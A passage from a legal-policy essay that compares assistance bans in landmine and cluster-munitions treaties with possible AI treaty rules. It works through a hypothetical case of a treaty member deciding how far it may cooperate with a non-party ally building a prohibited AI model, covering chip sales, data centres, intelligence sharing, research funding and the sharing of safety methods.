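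An assistance ban would have little to apply to in such a treaty, since it depends on the treaty prohibiting a main act. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does encourage members to help non-members act consistently with its terms and join it, much as Article 21(1) of the cluster munitions treaty has members recruit new ones.

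The table compares these texts with the assistance ban in the weapons treaties.

| Text | Does it bind the helper? | Does it reach non-parties' acts? | Does it cover development? | Does it provide for joint operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine and cluster munitions treaties | Yes | Yes, through help to "anyone" | Yes | Only the cluster munitions treaty |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft | Only those who transfer unlawful systems | Only as recipients of a transfer | Manufacture; designers must take the rules "into account" | No |
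| Experts' report, September 2026 | No; the chair deleted the transfer paragraph | No | Through reviews and testing, not a ban | No |
| ICRC proposal, August 2026 | No | No | Yes, for weapons triggered by people | No |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Researchers and chip suppliers, through direct controls | Yes, with protective action against them | Yes | Not its subject |
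| EU AI Act | Only sellers and users within its scope | Only if the output is used in the EU | No, apart from real-world testing | Military use is exempt; limited exemption for foreign police |
| Council of Europe convention | No | No | Mostly exempt | National defence is exempt |

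## How an AI red line could sort cooperation with states outside it

No AI treaty yet has rules on how a member should treat an ally that is building a prohibited system, so this section uses a hypothetical case. Country A has joined a treaty that bans members from developing, deploying or using a "covered system", defined as a general-purpose AI model whose training began after the treaty entered into force and took more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Country A's ally, B, has not joined. B has already built one such model, which helps its army choose targets, and is now training a larger one.

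*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the threshold used here slightly below the scale of the leading models of mid-2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the threshold. The rest of the case is invented. The ban on use matters for A's soldiers because a treaty that banned only development would let them help B use any model it had already developed.

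### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest rule copies the weapons treaties:

> No Party shall assist, encourage or induce anyone to develop, deploy or use a covered system.

Like the original bans, this bare ban leaves open what the helper must know and how closely the help must be linked to the prohibited activity, and these gaps matter more for AI. Read literally, the ban covers a power company in A that exports electricity to B's grid, because the company contributes to every model B trains. If the help must be closely linked to the model, the ban may miss a dealer in A who sells chips to B through two intermediaries.

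A second rule keeps that sentence and adds an exception modelled on Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention:

> Despite this ban, a Party may cooperate militarily with a non-Party that might develop or use a covered system. The Party may not develop or use such a system itself, or expressly request the use of one when the Party alone controls the choice of system.

Governments would argue about what "notwithstanding" means, as they do now. The results below assume it creates an exception, because otherwise the answers would be much the same as under the bare ban. The wording also protects only military cooperation. That gap has not shown up with cluster munitions, but it would matter for AI because most help would come from cloud companies, universities and investors.

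The third rule replaces the general verbs with lists:

> A Party shall not knowingly supply a non-Party with AI chips, chip-making equipment, computing, data, research or new finance for a covered system, or host such a system on its territory. A Party may fight beside a non-Party, share intelligence for a particular operation, carry ordinary network traffic and share the safety information listed in the annex, but its own personnel may not operate a covered system. The Parties may add to either list. Until they do, a Party may do anything on neither list.

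Such lists are easier to obey, but they go out of date and drafters overlook things. Cooling equipment isn't on the forbidden list, so a company in A could sell B the pumps that keep its chips from overheating. Scher and colleagues left a similar gap. They define AI hardware to include cooling, power supplies and networking, but their limits on sales to outsiders cover only chips and chipmaking equipment.

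The table's three middle columns apply the weapons treaties' record to the invented case. No government or published proposal has adopted the results. The last column gives the published draft's answer, where it has one. All the results assume that A knows what B is doing.

| Cooperation with B | Bare ban | Ban with a military exception | Closed list | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
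| Fighting beside B when its model picks targets | Allowed, unless A's forces help to run the model | Allowed, unless A's forces use the model themselves | Allowed, unless A's forces operate the model | Not covered |
| Sharing intelligence that the model will process | Banned | Allowed | Allowed for an operation, banned for training | Not covered |
| Hosting the data centre where B trains the model | Banned | Allowed if it is military | Banned | Banned |
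| Carrying B's files and commands over A's networks | Ordinary traffic allowed | Ordinary traffic allowed | Ordinary traffic allowed | Not covered |
| Selling chips | Banned if they are for the model | Allowed for B's army | Banned if they are for the model | Presumed refused, whatever the use |
| Renting out computing | Banned if it is for the model | Allowed for B's army | Banned if it is for the model | Allowed under monitoring, but not for covered training |
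| Joint research on the model | Banned | Joint development banned | Banned | Banned |
| Investing in the company that builds it | Disputed | Disputed | New money banned, existing shares allowed | Funding prohibited research banned |
| Sharing safety methods and test results | Probably banned if they help B deploy it | Allowed between armed forces | Allowed if in the annex | Not covered, unless the work is also prohibited research |

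### Fighting beside B and sharing intelligence

The officer in the coalition headquarters faces less difficulty with B's model than she did with cluster rockets. Suppose the model ranks enemy guns overnight, one of B's commanders approves the first on the list, and she clears the airspace in the morning. Her help with the rockets came before the prohibited act, because the ally had yet to fire. Here, the model had already produced its ranking when she came on duty, so although she is helping with the strike, which may be lawful, it is hard to say that she is helping anyone use the model.

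That answer changes if the model also guides the weapon and keeps choosing targets in flight, because she is then clearing the way for a use that is still in progress. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably make the same distinction, because a model that only ranks guns for a commander wouldn't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, set out in *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari 2026).

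Shared software poses a greater legal risk to A's officer than the strike itself. The navies of Australia, Britain and the United States, which cooperate under the AUKUS pact, are moving toward common command software, according to Global Security Review's *Allied autonomy is creating a new seam in extended deterrence*. The article adds that allies still have no clear statement of one another's rules on who may authorise an attack. If B's model runs inside a program that A's staff also use, an officer from A who sorts targets by the model's ranking is using the model herself. All three rules forbid that, including the one with an exception meant to protect her. Her government could ask for a version of the program without the ranking, which would be the software equivalent of a national caveat.

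Intelligence is harder to sort, because B can use the same drone video to locate a gun battery and later to train its next model. Under the bare ban, A may not knowingly supply the video for either purpose. The military exception seems to permit both, so A's air force could regularly supply training data to a project that A has promised never to undertake, which is probably the worst result in the table.

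The closed list separates the two purposes, but A can't see what B does with a copy. Intelligence services partly address this problem with what Scher and colleagues call the originator control principle, under which the recipient of shared intelligence may not pass it on without the source's permission. Country A could similarly forbid B to use the copy for training. A would have to rely on B's honesty, but it could stop sharing if B broke the condition.

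### B's data centre and A's networks

Suppose B's army builds a data centre in A and guards it with its own people. Governments already make similar arrangements for ordinary records. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a "data embassy" as a data centre in one country that is under another's jurisdiction and control, and traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. A Saudi draft law of 2025 would extend the idea. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the law's "private hub" as a data centre that would serve a single guest state and be governed entirely by that state's laws.

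A host with such an agreement could say, as Germany and Japan did about American landmines, that the site wasn't under its jurisdiction or control. Drafters can prevent this by tying the duty to a member's territory, as the nuclear ban treaty does. They would have good reason to, because A would be closer to hosting a weapons factory than a foreign stockpile. B would be continuously developing the prohibited system on A's land, with A's electricity, rather than storing rockets there for later use.

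The published draft takes the strict view, barring anyone within a member's jurisdiction from training a model above the threshold. It also requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared, monitored facility. B could still run older models there.

Country A could also learn far more about its tenant than Germany apparently knew about the shells at Miesau. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's link to the outside world, which would yield evidence of what the chips inside are doing. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips, but inspectors could look for those. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. B's army would be reluctant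 to accept inspectors, but A can make them a condition of the lease before construction starts, when it has the most bargaining power.

Network traffic is the opposite case, because nobody in A issues permits for it in the way German officials did for American convoys. B's engineers might send commands through A's cables to a cluster in a third country and later send the finished model back the same way. The traffic is normally encrypted, and A's telephone companies couldn't identify it without trying to break the encryption on everyone else's traffic too. So even the bare ban shouldn't cover ordinary carriage, much as a coastal state doesn't assist a foreign warship by letting it pass. A company that lays a private line to B's training cluster is in a different position, because it knows its customer and what the line is for.

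The weapons treaties define "transfer" to include a change of ownership and control. That definition doesn't work for model files, because a company in A could send B a complete model while keeping an identical copy and every legal right to it. An AI treaty would have to ban giving access to a model, regardless of who owns the file afterwards.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and agree on the routing with an international body. That would make it hard for a government to claim it didn't know about its own chip trade, but the duty doesn't seem to cover B's chips when they only pass through A's territory.

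### Chips and rented computing

Under the published draft, a member's company would by default be refused permission to sell AI chips to an outsider. An outsider could still rent chips in member states through the cloud, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, though according to the commentary members could ban this too.

The United States has recently moved in the stricter direction. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that US export controls limited sales of advanced chips to China but did not clearly cover Chinese companies renting the same computing power remotely. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power was not an export. The House voted in January 2026 to change that. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule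 to stop companies getting around the hardware limits through remote data centres, which Haslam's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (2026) describes as closing a loophole.

These are one country's controls on a rival, so they are weak evidence about treaties among allies, but they show how a closed list fails in practice. The controls listed specific hardware, companies built a business on what the list left out, and the government then had to shut that business down.

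Renting out computing power isn't obviously worse than selling chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut a tenant off, while nobody can recall a chip from B. But this advantage depends on whether the owner can see what the tenant is doing. The published draft assumes inspectors at every large data centre, and no such inspectorate exists today. Without one, renting is much like selling, except that no chips are shipped, and the American approach makes more sense.

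The monitoring would also have to be quick. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the threshold. On the same assumptions, 16,000 would need about 18 hours. A cloud company in A that reviewed its customers' activity once a month would find out long after it had helped one of them reach the threshold.

### Research and investment

The draft has its own ban on assistance, which covers only prohibited research. Members may not assist or encourage such research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each of the three governments would have to stop its own part. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains allowed.

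It is hard to know in advance which research will matter. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that in 2015 a team at Microsoft's research institute in China introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced the field. A research council in A that funded something similar with a university in B could honestly say it had no covered system in mind, and it would not be liable under the bare ban with a test of knowledge. The published draft would have an international body classify fields of research beforehand. This would give researchers a clearer answer but restrict many whose work would never have helped anyone cross the line.

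The military exception is narrower here than elsewhere in the table. As under Article 21, a joint design programme is still illegal even if both armies run it.

Investors in cluster munitions producers could say that their money went to a large company with many other products. That defence is much weaker for investors in a company whose main business is the covered model. But a strict rule would also burden investors far more. A giant technology company might by itself make up more than the 5 per cent of an index fund that the Dutch exemption allows, and A's pension funds would then have to give up many index funds. The closed list avoids this by banning only new finance, meaning loans and newly issued shares or bonds. It would not cover the help a company gets from demand for its existing shares, but that seems acceptable if it keeps pension funds out of the dispute.

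### Making B's system less dangerous

Suppose A's government testers discover that an enemy can fool B's model into marking a hospital as a gun position. If they tell B, fewer civilians will die by mistake, but B's army will also trust the model with more decisions. The cluster munitions treaty is harsh in the equivalent case. An engineer in a member state who helped an ally design bomblets with fewer duds would save lives, but would still violate the ban on helping to produce cluster munitions.

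The case for leniency is stronger with AI, because a badly controlled model could do harm far beyond the battlefield, including in state A. States have shared safety devices for similar reasons. Bucknall and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for it, since an accidental launch would have been a disaster for both countries. The locks presumably also made it easier for Moscow to keep weapons at the ready, but Washington could accept that drawback.

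Their study sorts safety work between rivals by four risks: the work could advance AI generally, advance the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw. They find less risk in research on verification and in shared protocols than in shared infrastructure and evaluations. They were concerned with national security, but A and B are allies, so the risk of sabotage matters less here. An assistance ban is meant to prevent the first two risks.

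Some safety methods also improve the product. Training a model on human feedback makes it both better behaved and more useful. Testing techniques can do the same, because testers try to draw out everything a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now build the instruction into their models. A demanding test of a dangerous ability can also give a developer a goal to work toward.

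An annex to the closed list could draw the line like this:

> A Party may share with any State warnings of dangerous faults, accident reports, verification methods, and standards for protecting model files from theft. It may not share training methods or techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, or certify a covered system as fit for use.

The ban on certifying follows from the argument over "clearing fires" in Afghanistan and Iraq. If B's generals won't deploy the model until A's testers approve it, that approval serves a safety function but also puts the model into service.

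This wording fails when only one fault is keeping B from deploying the model. Warning B then has the same effect as certifying the model, because B repairs the fault and deploys it. That seems worth accepting, since B might otherwise have deployed the model with the fault. The published draft doesn't address the question directly. Its technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, but these apply to limits on members' own training. The draft's ban doesn't cover safety research that neither advances AI toward superintelligence nor undermines verification, though it probably covers work that does both.

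### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Norway could end its part in the American mine stockpile by having the mines taken away, but nobody can take back a model once copies are in circulation. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above their threshold in mid-2025, many of which anyone could download for free. They concluded that a treaty could not stop people from using these models, only from retraining them on a large scale. A rule on assistance therefore has to take effect before the help is given. The cluster munitions treaty gives states eight years to destroy their stockpiles, but such a period would be useless for model files.

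Copying also lets people help others they have never met. A professor in A who publishes a better training method helps B and everyone else. Arms makers seldom publish their designs, so the weapons treaties barely had to address this. The published draft bans publishing prohibited research, which would raise problems under free speech laws. American courts have never settled whether the government may classify what private citizens work out for themselves, because the government dropped its 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

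The capability also belongs largely to companies and the people who work for them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. If one of them moves from A to a company in B, that may help B more than anything A's government could do. The bare ban on helping "anyone" might oblige A to stop its own citizens from taking such jobs, which few democracies would tolerate. Paying researchers to stay seems kinder and more realistic. The draft suggests monitoring where researchers work, and points to a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful employment.

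Most of what B needs also has innocent uses. The metalworks that made tungsten pellets faced the same difficulty, but it could at least ask for the drawings of the shell. No equivalent document would show A how a chip will be used, because the same hardware can run a hospital's software and train a covered model on the same day. A could find out only by monitoring the chip during use.

The definition of the main prohibited act may be the weakest point. An army can identify a cluster munition by counting the bomblets and checking how they work. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so drafters count the computing operations used in training instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same substitute, because a rule based directly on danger would require a better understanding of AI safety than researchers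 have. The substitute gets worse over time because models just under the threshold become more capable as methods improve, and A could help B build one without violating the ban.

Violations can also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think that states can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000, but that below 100 the search may become very difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical means of tracking chips but leaves out ordinary consumer hardware, legal and commercial obstacles, and objections based on sovereignty, which are the ones an ally would raise first. Confirming that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work is also much harder than confirming that a cluster isn't training a new one. If A can't find out whether B has crossed the line, a ban on knowingly helping B to cross it will seldom apply.

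### Strict wording and loose wording

A strict ban could keep B's allies out of the treaty. The governments that demanded Article 21 in 2008 said they needed it to join. Several of the United States' allies have also been cautious about far milder language than a strict ban. At the autonomous weapons talks in September 2025, 42 states said they favoured "meaningful human control". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, notes that Australia was not one of them and describes Australia's position as aligned with AUKUS.

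Loose wording did less damage to the cluster munitions treaty than it would do to an AI treaty. Britain kept the right to help the United States use cluster munitions, but it still gave up its own, which was valuable. Most countries could not build a covered AI system, so their promise not to build one achieves little. They would contribute more by withholding what B needs. According to Scher and colleagues, only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company makes around 90 per cent of those chips, and two or three firms dominate the market for the memory used with them. If the Netherlands joined under an exception that let ASML keep supplying B, its membership would have almost no effect.

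This suggests that the rules should be strict about supply and fairly lenient with soldiers. An officer who clears the airspace for a target that B's model has already chosen adds nothing to the model, and banning her work would risk A's alliance for no gain. A shipment of chip-making machines, however, could add years of production. The closed list comes closest to this division, if members can amend it quickly. In the published draft, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. A similar power over the list of forbidden supplies would have dealt with the cooling pumps within days.

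Some proposals would require more of A than any assistance ban. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the prohibition on outsiders themselves, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Under *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, credible evidence is enough to justify protective action. If another member moved to disable B's data centre, A might have to stand aside even though its defence treaty obliged it to help B. Anyone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger will find this duty reasonable, but it is hard to imagine a close ally of B agreeing to it while B stays out.

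Country A could put less drastic pressure on B by letting it qualify for some kinds of help without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits international inspectors to its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the inspectors' agency. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan and AI. A could likewise sell chips only to those of B's civilian data centres that accepted inspection. Help would then depend on what each site was doing, whether or not B had joined. B's hospitals and universities would have a reason to want inspectors, even if its army did not. A would still have to refuse chips for the data centre where B is training its larger model, and accept the quarrel that followed.
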